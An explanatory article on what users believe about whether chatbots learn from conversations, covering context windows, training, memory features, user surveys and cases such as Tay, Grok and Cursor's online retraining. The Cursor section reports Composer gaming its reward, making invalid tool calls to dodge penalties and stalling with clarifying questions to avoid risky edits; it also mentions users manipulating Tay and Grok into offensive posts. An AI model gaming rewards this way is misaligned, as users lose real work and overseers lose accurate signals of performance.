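# What users believe about whether chatbots learn from their conversations

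## What happens to a message sent to a chatbot

A chatbot such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini is a product built around a large language model, a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word. When someone sends a message, the company that runs the chatbot (OpenAI for ChatGPT, Anthropic for Claude, Google for Gemini) uses the model to produce a reply and saves a record of the exchange. It may later use some of those records to train another version of the model. Users see little of this process beyond the reply and have to guess at the rest.

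Anthropologists call such guesses folk theories. Kempton (1986), in *Two Theories of Home Heat Control*, used the term for explanations that people pick up from everyday experience or from one another, and use to make predictions and decide what to do. Specialists get their theories from scientific literature and controlled experiments instead. Kempton studied the household thermostat, which only switches the furnace on and off. The furnace runs at one rate, but many people treat the thermostat as a valve and think that turning it up further makes the heat come out faster. Kempton estimated from a few small studies that 25% to 50% of Americans held at least part of this valve theory.

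The valve theory is wrong about how the furnace works, but it correctly predicts that a higher setting burns more fuel, which happens because a warmer house loses more heat through its walls. One woman told Kempton that her husband, who correctly understood the thermostat as an on-off switch, wrongly argued from this that turning the heat down at night saved nothing. A false folk theory can therefore contain some truth and give people useful answers to everyday questions.

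Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, makes the same point about chatbots: each of the six misconceptions keeps a kernel of truth. Lin adds that "folk" describes the style of explanation and has nothing to do with the speaker's education, since researchers and policymakers hold folk theories too. On the subject of memory, Lin traces the common confusions to people running three different things together:

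- **Parametric memory** is whatever training has left in the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds.
- **Contextual memory** is the text that the model has in front of it for one reply.
- **External memory** is everything the product stores outside the model, including records of conversations, user profiles and documents.

An invented message shows how the three differ. A user types "my appointment with Dr Rossi has moved to Tuesday" in the middle of a chat.

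### The context window and the reply

Before the model receives that sentence, the product combines it with the company's standing instructions, the conversation so far, and anything it has fetched from a search or from stored notes. This combined text is the context window. It has a maximum length, measured in tokens, the short chunks into which the software cuts all text. In a long enough chat, the earliest messages drop out of the window, and the mention of Dr Rossi eventually would too. The product assembles the context again for each reply. The software developer Willison (2024), in *Training is not the same as chatting*, describes the model as a stateless function, meaning that its output depends on the text that goes in and nothing carries over unless the product puts it into the next input.

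Running the finished model on the context is called inference. The model consists of its weights plus code that uses them. There are a great many weights: GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, has 175 billion, according to Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*. The code combines the context with the weights to give a score to every token in a vocabulary of tens of thousands. It converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one, draws a token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and starts again. In symbols, the reply is a draw from

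$$p(\text{reply} \mid \text{context};\ \theta)$$

where θ (theta) stands for all the weights together. In words, this is the probability of a reply, given this context, with these weights. Everything about Dr Rossi sits to the left of the semicolon. The weights sit to the right, and the calculation uses them without altering them. *RPRA* (2026), a paper on making inference cheaper, writes the same quantity out token by token:

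$$p(y_1,\dots,y_L \mid x;\ \theta)=\prod_{t=1}^{L} p(y_t \mid y_{<t},\, x;\ \theta)$$

Here x is the prompt, y with a number is one token of the reply, and y with "<t" is the part of the reply already written. The chance of the whole reply is the product of the chances of its tokens, all computed with the same weights θ. Because each token is drawn at random, the same weights can give different answers to the same question, so a changed answer is weak evidence that the model has learned anything.

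If the user asks ten minutes later which day the appointment falls on, the reply will very probably be Tuesday, because the word is in the context and raises the probability of that answer. Researchers call this in-context learning. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, dates its broad demonstration in large language models to 2020, when researchers showed that a model could pick up a task from examples in its context without any change to its weights. Within the chat, in-context learning does much of what a layperson would expect learning to do, but the effect ends when the text leaves the context window.

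The weights also stay fixed for a practical reason. Willison quotes an Anthropic engineer, Jason Clinton, as saying that tens of thousands of servers load identical copies of Claude's model file, and that the file never changes once loaded. To write Dr Rossi's new date into the weights during the chat, Anthropic would have to either change the file for everybody or keep a separate version for one person. Clinton was describing Claude 3, a model from 2024, but fixed weights are still normal. *Continual Learning Exam* tested 17 set-ups of frontier agents in 2026 with the weights frozen throughout, and anything the agents carried from one task to the next was stored outside the model.

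### The log, the memory feature and the reviewer

After the chatbot replies, the company keeps a log of the conversation on its servers. The log lets the user reopen the chat later, and the company may need it for support, security or legal reasons. Saving the log does not change the model's weights. Deleting a chat does not immediately erase it from the log. OpenAI removes deleted chats from its systems within 30 days, unless it needs to keep them for security or legal reasons or has already separated them from the user's account.

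If the user has a memory feature switched on, the product may also save a note such as "appointment with Dr Rossi on Tuesday" and insert it into the context of later chats. The note is for the user's benefit, and ChatGPT keeps it apart from the chat history, so that, as OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* explains, deleting the original chat does not automatically delete the note. In Lin's terms the note is external memory while it sits in the store and contextual memory once the product has inserted it. *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025), a technical survey, accordingly treats the border between those two kinds as blurred in practice. The border with the weights is much sharper, and *Continual Learning Exam* has a compact notation for it. Let θ be the weights and s everything that the system stores outside them. An update from experience can then change either or both:

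$$(\theta_n,\ s_n)\ \longrightarrow\ (\theta_{n+1},\ s_{n+1})$$

When a chatbot's weights are frozen, a message updates its stored information but not its weights. A user who says the chatbot has learned about an appointment is right in the sense that the appointment has been stored, but the chatbot's weights haven't changed.

A person may read the message as well. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* says that human reviewers, some of them working for outside firms, look at a subset of chats, judge whether the replies were poor, inaccurate or harmful, and suggest better ones. Google disconnects a chat from the user's account before sending it to those firms. That step alone would not remove Dr Rossi's name from the message, and Google warns users not to enter confidential information they would not want a reviewer to see. At OpenAI, authorised staff and contractors may open a chat to investigate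 abuse or a security incident, to give support, to handle legal matters and, unless the user has opted out, to improve the models. Review gives the company a verdict and perhaps a rewritten reply to store, but reading and marking a chat does not change the model's weights either.

### The dataset and the retraining run

Before a company can train on a log, it has to turn the log into a dataset, a prepared collection of examples. Whether the Rossi message gets that far depends on the user's settings and type of account. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the company may train on conversations from personal accounts unless the user opts out, but by default it does not train on those from business accounts. The preparation removes some identifying information. Anthropic's *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?* describes software that cuts the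 link between a chat and the user's ID, and other tools that filter or obscure sensitive data. Such a filter might blank out "Dr Rossi", or it might miss the name, since a surname in a sentence about a calendar does not look especially sensitive. The resulting example is intended for building models, but at this stage it is still stored text and has not changed any model's weights.

The weights change only in a training run. In its basic form, the run takes a passage from the dataset, has the model predict each next token, measures the error against the token that really came next, and adjusts the weights to make the error smaller. Aboulalaâ writes the adjustment as what mathematicians call gradient descent:

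$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta_k)$$

L is the error, usually called the loss. For a single token, it is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token. Suppose the correct token after "my appointment with Dr Rossi has moved to" is "Tuesday", and the current weights give it a probability of 0.20. The loss is then 1.61. If an adjustment raises the probability to 0.25, the loss falls to 1.39, though a real step would usually change it far less. The gradient, ∇L, is a list with one entry for each weight, and each entry is how steeply the loss would rise if that weight increased. Subtracting the gradient therefore moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss. The learning rate, η (eta), is a small positive number that keeps the step short.

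Unlike the formula for a reply, which uses a given θ to produce new text, this training formula uses given text to change θ. Training also averages the gradient over a batch of examples before each step, so the Rossi sentence contributes only part of any one small change. Most sentences like it probably leave the model slightly better at predicting how people write about appointments, without a record of the particular patient and doctor. OpenAI and Anthropic both stress that their models do not store text as a database would. Lin accepts that most output recombines patterns from many sources, but points out that models can also reproduce snippets of their training text, especially boilerplate and famous passages.

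Retraining can also use methods other than predicting the next word of an old chat. In later stages of training, as Anthropic describes them, people evaluate several replies to the same prompt, and the model is trained to produce the kind they prefer. A reviewer's improved answer to the Rossi message could be used here as an example of a good reply. The measure of error differs, but Lin stresses that these stages change the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills, rather than just adding a filter on top.

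The run ends with a new set of weights, which the company tests and may release as a later model. That release may come long after the user sent the message. heise online's *Opt-out required* reports that Anthropic explained why it stores training chats for up to five years by saying that the models it was then releasing had begun development 18 to 24 months earlier. According to Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?*, a user who changes their mind in the meantime can keep the message out of future runs, but not out of a run that has already started or a model that is already trained.

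Some companies update their models much faster. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor, a maker of programming tools, retrains its coding model on the behaviour of its live users. In each cycle, Cursor gathers billions of tokens from user interactions, converts users' responses into reward signals, computes new weights, and checks the result for regressions before release. This takes about five hours, so a programmer may well spend the afternoon using weights shaped in part by that morning's users. The new weights still come from a separate training run over pooled data, which needs large batches to make progress, so one person's correction has very little effect. The weights are fixed while the model writes a reply, but the company decides how long they stay fixed afterwards, which can be anywhere from hours to years.

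### Five beliefs about the route

Almost none of this is visible from the chat window, which leaves room for several folk theories about where the message goes. Five of them, as a user might put them, are these:

1. The chatbot learns as we talk, so what I tell it changes the model there and then.
2. The chatbot remembers me from one conversation to the next.
3. My words go into the model and may come out in its replies to other people.
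4. The company neither keeps nor uses what I type.
5. My ratings, the thumbs up or thumbs down that I give a reply, teach the chatbot.

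## What interviews and surveys have found about users' beliefs

To study these beliefs, some researchers have interviewed about twenty people per study, had them draw what happens to a message, and sorted the drawings into types. Others have given multiple-choice surveys to hundreds or thousands of people. Interviews can reveal a person's whole theory, including parts that no pollster would have thought to ask about, but twenty volunteers can't show how common that theory is. Surveys can show this, but only for the answers that pollsters list. So far, pollsters have asked how a chatbot writes a reply and whether companies train on chats, but not whether the chatbot learns during the conversation.

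### How people think a reply comes about

*"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2024) reports the most detailed interviews. In July and August 2023, the researchers interviewed 19 people, 18 of whom used ChatGPT and one Microsoft's Bing chat. They recruited participants through Prolific, a website that finds people for research, and among their own acquaintances. Most participants used a chatbot at least weekly, because people with less experience had little to say in the pilot interviews. Nine had a technical background. In interviews lasting 60 to 90 minutes, each participant drew and explained a diagram of how the chatbot uses what they type, both to produce a reply and to improve the service. The interviewer explained how the system works only after the participant had done this.

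The researchers sorted the accounts of the reply into three models:

- Model A, "ChatGPT is magic", had four adherents. A message goes in and an answer comes out. One woman called the part in between a black box that she had never thought about.
- Model B, "ChatGPT is a super searcher", had eight. The chatbot picks keywords out of the message, searches the internet or a database built from it, and puts together what it finds. One participant added human staff to the process, and another thought that the database contained users' own conversations.
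- Model C, "ChatGPT is a stochastic parrot", had six, all of them technically trained. A single trained model writes the reply one word at a time, by probability, from the message and the words already written.

One participant is not listed under any of the three models. Only Model C matches how inference works. Model B is partly right, since some replies draw on a web search, but the model still has to generate the answer. Lin, summarizing the user studies, also lists confusing generating with searching as a recurring mistake.

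The idea also appeared in a national survey of 2,301 American adults, conducted in August 2025 by the Searchlight Institute, a think tank, and Tavern Research. The results were weighted to represent the country, with a margin of error of 3.2 percentage points. Their report covered attitudes to AI, but they also released the data, and *How do people think AI works?* (2026), an essay on the education scholar Punya Mishra's website, gives the answers to the questions about how AI works. Asked what an AI is doing when it responds to a prompt, 45% of people chose "looking up the exact answer in a database". Another 28% correctly chose guessing the next words from learned patterns, 21% chose following a script of prewritten responses, and 6% chose a human in the background writing each answer.

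With four options, guessing would give the right answer 25% of the time, so 28% is hardly evidence of knowledge. The 45% who chose the database answer are well above chance, so the idea clearly appeals to people. It is harder to know whether they believed it before the pollster suggested it. The four shares add up to 100%, so no one was recorded as not knowing, and some respondents probably picked the answer that sounded most familiar. The interviews help because Zhang's participants had to come up with their own explanations, and eight of the 19 still described a search.

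Regular users did no better than everyone else, with 27% choosing word prediction and 44% choosing the database. If these are the 30% of respondents who use chatbots at least sometimes, there are about 690 of them, and the margin of error is nearly six points. The survey therefore rules out a large advantage for regular users, but not a small one. This is not very surprising, because a chat window looks much the same whether the software predicts words or looks them up.

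Frequent users did do better on a question about how AI systems learned to write. Among all respondents, 39% chose the answer that the AI had read huge amounts of text, 33% said programmers had written rules, and 23% said people had typed in answers to millions of questions. College graduates also did better than people without degrees, and older people tended to choose the answer about programmers. The essay counts the typed-in answers as wrong, which is a little strict, since reviewers' answers can be used in retraining. More importantly, the question is about past learning, so someone can answer it correctly and still think that the AI goes on learning from every chat.

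A third kind of evidence comes from what people type. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) uses WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. The researchers chose eight misconceptions that they could recognise from the wording of a prompt, had a language model flag conversations that might contain them, and checked the results by hand. Of the 754 conversations they checked, 450 (60%) contained at least one possible misconception. This is not the rate among programmers' chats in general, because the language model had already picked out likely cases. A prompt is also weak evidence of a belief, because a programmer who asks a chatbot for something it cannot do may think that it can, or may just be asking in case it works. The researchers themselves call the misconceptions inferences from the text.

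### What people think happens to their words afterwards

The other half of the drawing task dealt with how the chatbot improves, and Zhang and colleagues found two models. Eight people held Model D, "User input is a quality indicator". They thought that the company uses what they type to judge whether they were satisfied, and that the system gradually gives more replies like the ones users liked. In some versions, when somebody else asks a similar question, the chatbot uses the earlier message to find an answer that got a good rating. One woman imagined human reviewers labelling old replies good or bad and deciding which ones to reuse. In this model, the content of a message does not become part of what the chatbot writes later, and another participant could not see how the zip code she had typed could affect a future reply.

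Ten people held Model E, "User input is training data", and thought that their words could influence later replies. Five had a technical background. The other five did not know how the training worked but still expected the chatbot to reuse their information.

Of these ten, eight expected their input to improve the model that everybody uses, and two expected it to improve a personal model. One of those two had noticed ChatGPT's answers getting much better during a single thread and concluded that the model adapts to each user. Her observation was accurate, but she misread the cause, which was probably in-context learning. The other was reluctant to share her account because she thought someone else's messages would spoil the training.

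Zhang and colleagues list the participants under each model, so it is possible to cross the two halves of the task:

| Account of the reply | Model D: quality indicator | Model E: training data | Neither D nor E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A: magic | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Model B: super searcher | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Model C: stochastic parrot | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| None of the three | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The people who pictured a search split evenly over what happens to their words, while five of the six who pictured word prediction also thought of their words as training data. The numbers are tiny, but the pattern makes some sense. Someone who knows that the reply comes from a trained model is likely to wonder what the company trains it on, and someone who pictures a search has less reason to. Four of the super searchers in the table were wrong about how the chatbot produces its reply but broadly right about what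 happens to their data. One technically trained woman described word prediction correctly but thought of her messages only as a sign of quality.

These counts are weak evidence about users in general. The 19 interviewees were not a random sample, and even if they had been, ten out of 19 would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 29% to 76%. The counts also depend on how the researchers interpreted the transcripts. Two researchers coded six interviews independently and reconciled their differences, then divided the other 13 between them. They chose not to calculate how often they agreed. A borderline case between Models D and E could have been assigned to either. The researchers had also set out to learn how people think their input improves the service, so they were unlikely to meet anyone who thought the company makes no use of it.

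Li, Kim and Lou (2026), in *Into the black box*, used focus groups to find out where laypeople's theories come from. They found that people interpret terms such as "machine learning", try the chatbot out and draw conclusions from what it does, and compare it with familiar objects. Each of these could lead to a false belief about learning. Engineers use "machine learning" for the way they build a model, but someone who hears that ChatGPT is a product of machine learning could reasonably suppose that it is still learning. The woman whose thread kept improving drew her conclusion from trying the chatbot. The comparison with a search engine may well be the source of the super searcher. A product's vocabulary can also mislead, and some of the people interviewed for *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025) thought a memory feature was further training of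 the model.

Focus groups suit this kind of question because participants have to explain their beliefs to one another. They are a poor way to measure how common each belief is, since a participant who had no theory beforehand may adopt someone else's. According to Li and colleagues, these theories also shape the strategies people develop for dealing with chatbots, which makes them worth studying even when we don't know how common they are.

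### Which companies people think receive their data

How users picture the company matters as well as how they picture the model, because the company keeps the conversation logs and decides what to train on. In *Users' Mental Models of Generative AI Chatbot Ecosystems* (2025), Wang, Wang and colleagues asked 21 people in the United States to draw how data flows through the wider system. The interviews took place in early 2024, around the time Google renamed its chatbot from Bard to Gemini. Each participant went through the steps of booking a New York hotel with both Gemini and ChatGPT, about half starting with each, using a shared account and invented personal details. Gemini used Google's own hotel service, while ChatGPT used an add-on from Expedia, a separate company.

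The drawings fell into four models, named after the part that the chatbot plays:

| Model | What the participant pictured | Gemini | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key Player | The chatbot does most of the work and exchanges data with its parent company | 4 | 0 |
| Medium | The chatbot is a window, and the parent company deals with the booking service | 4 | 0 |
| Representation | The chatbot and the parent company are the same thing | 4 | 0 |
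| Agent | The chatbot passes data straight to the booking service, and the parent company plays no part | 9 | 21 |

With Gemini, 12 of the 21 people gave Google some role. One reasoned that anything she shared with Gemini also went to Google, which would store it and use it to sell her things. With ChatGPT, nobody included OpenAI in the flow of data. Google's name is much better known than OpenAI's, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the companies' reputations influenced the drawings.

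Some of the 21 participants may have thought OpenAI kept a copy of the chat even though they left the company out of their drawings of a hotel booking. The exercise was also slightly artificial, because ChatGPT could not complete a booking at the time and Gemini did so unreliably. When a booking failed, the researchers showed the participant a screenshot of a successful one from Gemini. The study is good evidence that people can use a chatbot without having its operator in mind. It doesn't show whether they think the model learns, because Wang and colleagues asked only where data goes.

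### How many people know about training and the opt-out

*Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (Grosse and Ebert, 2025) has the best figures on these beliefs. In June and July 2024, Grosse and Ebert used Prolific to screen 3,270 British adults, a sample that closely matched the population in age, gender and ethnicity. They invited the 36% who used a chatbot at least once a week to take a longer survey. After removing people who rushed or failed a quality check, they had 906 regular users, 93% of whom used ChatGPT. They asked whether the chatbot's parent company uses people's inputs to build a new version that gives better responses, and whether people can opt out of this. Respondents could answer "I don't know" to either question.

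| Question | Yes | No | I don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the company use your inputs to build a new version? | 35.8% | 10.5% | 53.8% |
| Is it possible to opt out? | 14.1% | 9.4% | 76.5% |

If "unaware" covers everyone who did not answer yes, 64% were unaware of training and 86% were unaware of the opt-out. But only about one person in ten believed that the company does not train on what they type. More than half had no view, or none they would commit to. Some of the people who said no may have been right about their own chats, since 601 of the 906 used chatbots at work, perhaps through business accounts.

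At least 60% of the people who knew that companies train on inputs did not know that they could opt out. The training was known to 324 people and the opt-out to 128, so even if all 128 were among the 324, the other 196 knew only about the training. Similarly, 14 of the 18 ChatGPT users whom Zhang and colleagues interviewed in 2023 had not heard of the opt-out, and the four who had heard of it all had a technical background.

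The survey is well worded, because "a new version" describes retraining accurately and does not suggest that a chatbot changes as people use it. But people who sign up to a website for online studies are probably more comfortable with technology than the average chatbot user, so the true level of awareness may be lower. Grosse and Ebert also asked who can see what people share with their chatbots, and offered answers ranging from "Only myself" through the company's employees and other users of the same chatbot to potentially everyone on the internet. The responses would be the best available measure of people's fear that their words reach strangers, but the published results omit them.

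More recently, DuckDuckGo, best known for its private search engine, questioned 1,944 American adults between 17 and 27 June 2026 for its *Survey*. It found that 53% did not know, or were not sure, that most chatbots train on conversations by default. Only 25% knew that courts or law enforcement can subpoena chats. The survey also listed six facts about how companies store, review and disclose chats, such as that employees can read them. None of the six were known to 43% of respondents, or to a third of self-described active AI users.

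DuckDuckGo has a stake in these results because it runs a rival private chat service, Duck.ai, which it recommends in the same article. The survey used quotas to match the census on age, gender and region, but the results are unweighted, so they are not corrected for other ways the online panel may differ from the public, such as education. The stated margin of error of 2.2 points covers only random sampling error. However, the form of the question may have made people look better informed than they are. DuckDuckGo says it asked respondents whether they knew certain facts, and it is easier to claim to have known a fact than to recall it unprompted.

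In both surveys, more than half of the people could not say with confidence that chatbot companies train on conversations. The difference between DuckDuckGo's 53% and the 64% from Britain does not show that awareness rose in two years, because the surveys are too different. Grosse and Ebert questioned only weekly users, in another country, about the company behind their own chatbot. DuckDuckGo included people who do not use AI at all and asked about most chatbots.

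### The missing question about live learning

The largest recent survey has no published question that tests whether people know how a chatbot learns or what companies train on, though some of its questions have not been released. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports on 5,119 adults surveyed by the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organisation, from 17 to 23 February 2026. The sample represents the US adult population, with a margin of error of 1.6 points, and 49% used chatbots. The closest published question is about security, and 71% expect the increased use of AI to make their personal information less secure. People can worry about this whatever they believe about how chatbots learn, or without having any belief about it. Pew also asked chatbot users how confident they were in their ability to use one, and 37% were extremely or very confident.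 They were rating their own skill, and the Searchlight data give little reason to think that people come to understand how chatbots write by using them.

No representative survey appears to have asked people directly whether a chatbot learns from a conversation as it happens, and the existing questions don't show who believes this. Someone who is sure that ChatGPT changes with every message would probably answer yes when Grosse and Ebert ask whether the company uses inputs to build a new version, and would then count as well informed. The Searchlight question about replies has no option for a chatbot that learns on the spot, so the same person could have chosen any of its four answers.

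Only the interviews offer evidence that users believe chatbots learn from them as they talk, and that evidence is indirect. Model E covers whether users' words become training data, but not how soon. The clearest example of a belief in live learning is the woman who saw her thread improve. The closest thing to a count is the two participants out of 19 who expected a personal model. Even in a random sample, that result would be compatible with anything from about 1% to 33% of users. Most people may think chatbots learn from them as they talk, but no survey has shown this. To measure it, a pollster would have to offer separate answers for learning during the chat, learning in a later training run and no learning at all, as well as a "don't know" option, which more than half of respondents chose when Grosse and Ebert offered it.

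## The belief that the chatbot learns while you talk to it

When users correct a chatbot, its replies change in ways that would suggest fast learning in a new colleague. If a user asks for shorter paragraphs, the next reply has them. If the user points out a mistake, the chatbot usually apologises, gives the right answer and often promises to do better next time. Answers also tend to become more useful as the user explains more about the problem, which led one of Zhang and colleagues' interviewees to conclude that ChatGPT was adapting to her.

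The belief also fits what people know about minds and computers. As Willison reconstructs the reasoning, people constantly update their knowledge from what others tell them, and computers have much better memories than people, so a computer that holds conversations should remember all of them. The term "machine learning" suggests the same thing, and a chatbot may well confirm it when asked. Riemer and Peter (2025), in *AI doesn’t really ‘learn’*, a University of Sydney article, point out that AI systems often state confidently that they are learning systems, and that many reports and even academic papers describe them that way too.

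Some companies present their products as learning from users. Chatbots Behaving Badly's *Their AI Children Never Had to Go to School*, a commentator's blog post, describes companion apps that invite users to teach their AI, help it grow and advance through levels. It also reports that two women at an AI conference told a vendor their "AI children" were doing very well at school. The women had set their chatbots homework in English, mathematics and biology, and took offence when the vendor said that an AI model would already know much of the material. The story is second-hand, but Willison has also heard from people who spent weeks pasting information into ChatGPT, hoping to train a better bot.

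### How a model with fixed weights follows a correction

Suppose a user asks when the library in their town closes on Saturdays, and the chatbot answers 5 p.m. The user replies that it has closed at 2 p.m. since the spring, and the chatbot thanks them. A few messages later the user asks again, and this time the answer is 2 p.m. This is in-context learning, and it works roughly as follows:

1. The context window holds the first question, the wrong answer, the correction and the new question.
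2. The model processes this text token by token. For each token, it calculates how relevant the earlier tokens are and draws more information from the relevant ones. Researchers call this attention.
3. When the reply reaches the point where a time should come, the correction counts as highly relevant, because it is about the same library and the same day. The wrong time is in the context too, but the user's next message contradicts it.
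4. The probability of "2 p.m." therefore rises, and the chatbot very likely gives that answer.

The model can follow a correction made during a conversation because its training text included many passages in which someone makes a correction and the rest of the passage respects it. Its weights already hold a general ability to continue a text consistently, so they don't need to change for each new correction. In-context learning also goes beyond copying. A user can paste in ten customer emails marked "urgent" or "can wait", and the model will often sort the eleventh correctly, although nobody has stated the rule. To the user, this looks like teaching someone a task by example.

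The resemblance is imperfect. The model tends to follow a correction whether or not it is true, so a user who wrongly insisted on 9 p.m. might well get 9 p.m. back. Errors also stay in the context, where they can make later answers worse, just as corrections can make them better. Willison recommends starting a fresh chat when a model keeps making obvious mistakes or refuses a valid question. After a correction, the model is likely to promise to do better next time because people often write something similar, but with the memory feature off, the promise doesn't save anything for the next chat.

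Whether a chatbot learns during a conversation depends partly on the definition of learning. If learning means doing better because of something it has just been told, the chatbot does learn, and researchers use the word in much the same way when they speak of in-context learning. But users who infer that the model itself has changed are mistaken, and this leads them to make false predictions about what will happen outside that conversation.

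### The same question in three places

The library example can be used to test those predictions. Suppose the user has switched off the memory features and web search, and that without the correction the model gives "2 p.m." a probability of 5%. The percentages are invented, but the pattern is the one to expect from fixed weights:

| Where someone asks | What the context contains about the library | Chance of "2 p.m." | Likely reply |
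|---|---|---|---|
| The same thread | The first answer, the correction and the new question | 95% | 2 p.m. |
| A new thread on the same account | The question alone | 5% | 5 p.m. |
| Another person's account | The question alone | 5% | 5 p.m. |

All three replies depend on the same weights, but only the first also depends on the correction. If the correction had changed the weights, "2 p.m." would have become more likely in a new thread, even with only the question in the context. The reply on the other person's account distinguishes two versions of the belief. If the model learned privately for each user, as two of Zhang's interviewees expected, it would give the corrected time in the user's new thread but not on the other account. If a shared model learned immediately, it would give the corrected time in both.

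One attempt at this test proves little because replies vary at random. About 50 of every 1,000 people who tried it would get the corrected time in a new thread by luck. In practice, the product might also find the right time through a web search or insert it from a saved note, or the company might have released a new model in the meantime. A fair test would rule out these explanations and ask the question many times before and after the correction.

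### Where the experts' correction goes too far

Willison's advice, from May 2024, follows from the table's second row. A model starts each new chat without the content of earlier ones, and he sees no point at all in telling it something to improve its knowledge for future conversations. He adds that even a model running on a person's own computer probably won't learn from what they type. In that case, the limit comes from how the software runs the model, not from a company's policy.

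Riemer and Peter make the same distinction between "training-time learning", which happens while a company builds the model, and "run-time learning", which would happen while people use it. They say that systems with run-time learning exist but usually do a single task, such as recommending films on Netflix. ChatGPT doesn't learn this way, so a user can't teach it a fact that it would then use to correct its answers to other people (the table's third row).

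Both accounts are right about what happens to the model during a conversation, but some of their wording is too strong. "No point at all" leaves out memory features, which Willison describes later in the article, and the chance that the company will train on the chat, which he also concedes. One person's correction of a library's opening hours will probably never make a difference through training, but thousands of similar corrections to a common error might.

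Riemer and Peter go further and suggest that one could say AI systems don't learn at all, because training is how companies build them, not how they work. This makes the distinction memorable but dismisses in-context learning, which is most of what users have noticed. Their phrase "once trained, the learning stops" is true of a particular set of weights, but a company can replace the weights its product uses. They expect this to require "highly costly retraining", or fine-tuning for smaller adjustments, but Cursor's five-hour cycle shows that a company can replace weights several times a day.

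### Tay

Microsoft's Tay is the best-known chatbot that the public expected to learn from its conversations. Microsoft released it on Twitter on 23 March 2016 and promised that it would get smarter the more people chatted with it. Users soon got it to post racist and sexist messages, and Microsoft took it offline within a day. The company apologised and blamed a coordinated attack that exploited a vulnerability.

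Some of the worst posts from Tay, Microsoft's 2016 chatbot, came from users telling it to repeat after them, which requires no learning. That weakens the story as evidence that a chatbot absorbs whatever it hears, though people often tell it as proof. Microsoft never published a full account of how Tay used its conversations, so it is hard to say how many of the other posts came from a lasting change to the system. Tay also predates today's large language models. Still, Microsoft itself said that talking to Tay would teach it, which gave people forming their idea of chatbots in 2016 a reason to believe that chatbots learn this way.

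A similar episode in July 2025 shows how hard it is to tell from outside what caused a chatbot's behavior. Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, posted antisemitic remarks, including praise for Hitler. According to CBS News, Musk said that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and too easy to manipulate. That explanation is about what users put into the model's context, and it would apply even if the model's weights never changed.

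### Programming tools that retrain within hours

The clearest cases of fast learning from users come from Cursor, which makes programming tools. Its Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit after every keystroke or cursor movement and, if its confidence is high enough, shows a suggestion that the programmer can accept with the Tab key. In September 2025, Cursor announced a new version that it had trained on users' decisions to accept or reject suggestions.

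Products can use this kind of data without touching the language model. In 2022, the programmer Parth Thakkar found that GitHub Copilot, a rival tool, passed 11 facts about the situation, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the last suggestion, to a small separate model. If the resulting score was below 15%, Copilot showed nothing. Cursor wanted to change the Tab model itself, so that it would not produce the bad suggestions in the first place. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the method with a simplified set of rewards: 0.75 for a suggestion that the programmer accepts, −0.25 for one that they reject, and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for showing a suggestion is

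$$0.75p-0.25(1-p)=p-0.25$$

This is positive only when p is above 25%, so a model trained for reward should stay silent when a suggestion is less likely than that to succeed. The training step then uses a standard result called the policy gradient theorem:

$$\nabla J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\big[R(x,a)\,\nabla\log p(a\mid x;\ \theta)\big]$$

J is the average reward, x is the programmer's code, a is the suggestion or the decision to show nothing, and R is the reward that followed. The symbol 𝔼 means an average over many cases. Moving the weights in this direction makes rewarded suggestions more likely and rejected ones less likely. The formula holds only if the suggestions in the average came from the current weights, so after each update Cursor has to release the new version to users and collect new data. Doing this took 1.5 to 2 hours.

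The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate, so the number of accepted suggestions was almost unchanged (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). The model had improved mainly by making fewer unwanted suggestions.

Tab's users do teach it within hours, then, but collectively. Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day, or about 33 million in two hours. Even if Cursor trained on every request, a programmer who triggered a thousand in that time would account for only one in 33,000. Everyone also gets the same updated model, which reflects what it learned on average from all users.

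Tab could count as one of Riemer and Peter's single-task exceptions. Composer, which Cursor described in March 2026, is harder to treat as an exception because it takes instructions in ordinary language and edits whole projects, much as a chatbot would. Cursor adjusts all the model's weights in a cycle of about five hours. Jackson and colleagues tested the effect on live users of Composer 1.5 and report that its edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often and that users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. These gains are useful to a company with many customers, but too small for one person to notice from morning to afternoon. A programmer who feels that Composer has improved a great deal during a session is probably noticing in-context learning.

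Composer also picked up habits that no user had meant to teach. Cursor at first discarded examples in which the model made an invalid request to a tool, such as a command to read a file. Composer learned to make invalid requests when it was likely to fail at a task, because this avoided a negative reward. At another point, it began asking clarifying questions to put off risky edits, because it was not penalized for code it had not written. The rate of editing fell until Cursor changed the reward. Training on users' reactions teaches the model whatever raises the company's measure of those reactions, which may differ from what any user meant to teach.

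The rapid updates also start from a model that already has most of its general knowledge. Cursor built a later version, Composer 2.5, on Kimi K2.5, an openly available model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Cursor can afford an update every five hours because it doesn't have to repeat the expensive first stage of training each time.

### How often Grok changes

Among general chatbots, Grok has come with the boldest promises of quick improvement. After Grok posted antisemitic messages in 2025, xAI said the millions of users on X allowed it to "quickly identify and update the model where training could be improved". The statement describes xAI finding faults and then retraining the model, with no timetable, but a user could easily take it to mean that Grok learns from the conversation. xAI also said it had acted to ban hate speech before Grok posts, a safeguard that a company can add without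 changing the model's weights.

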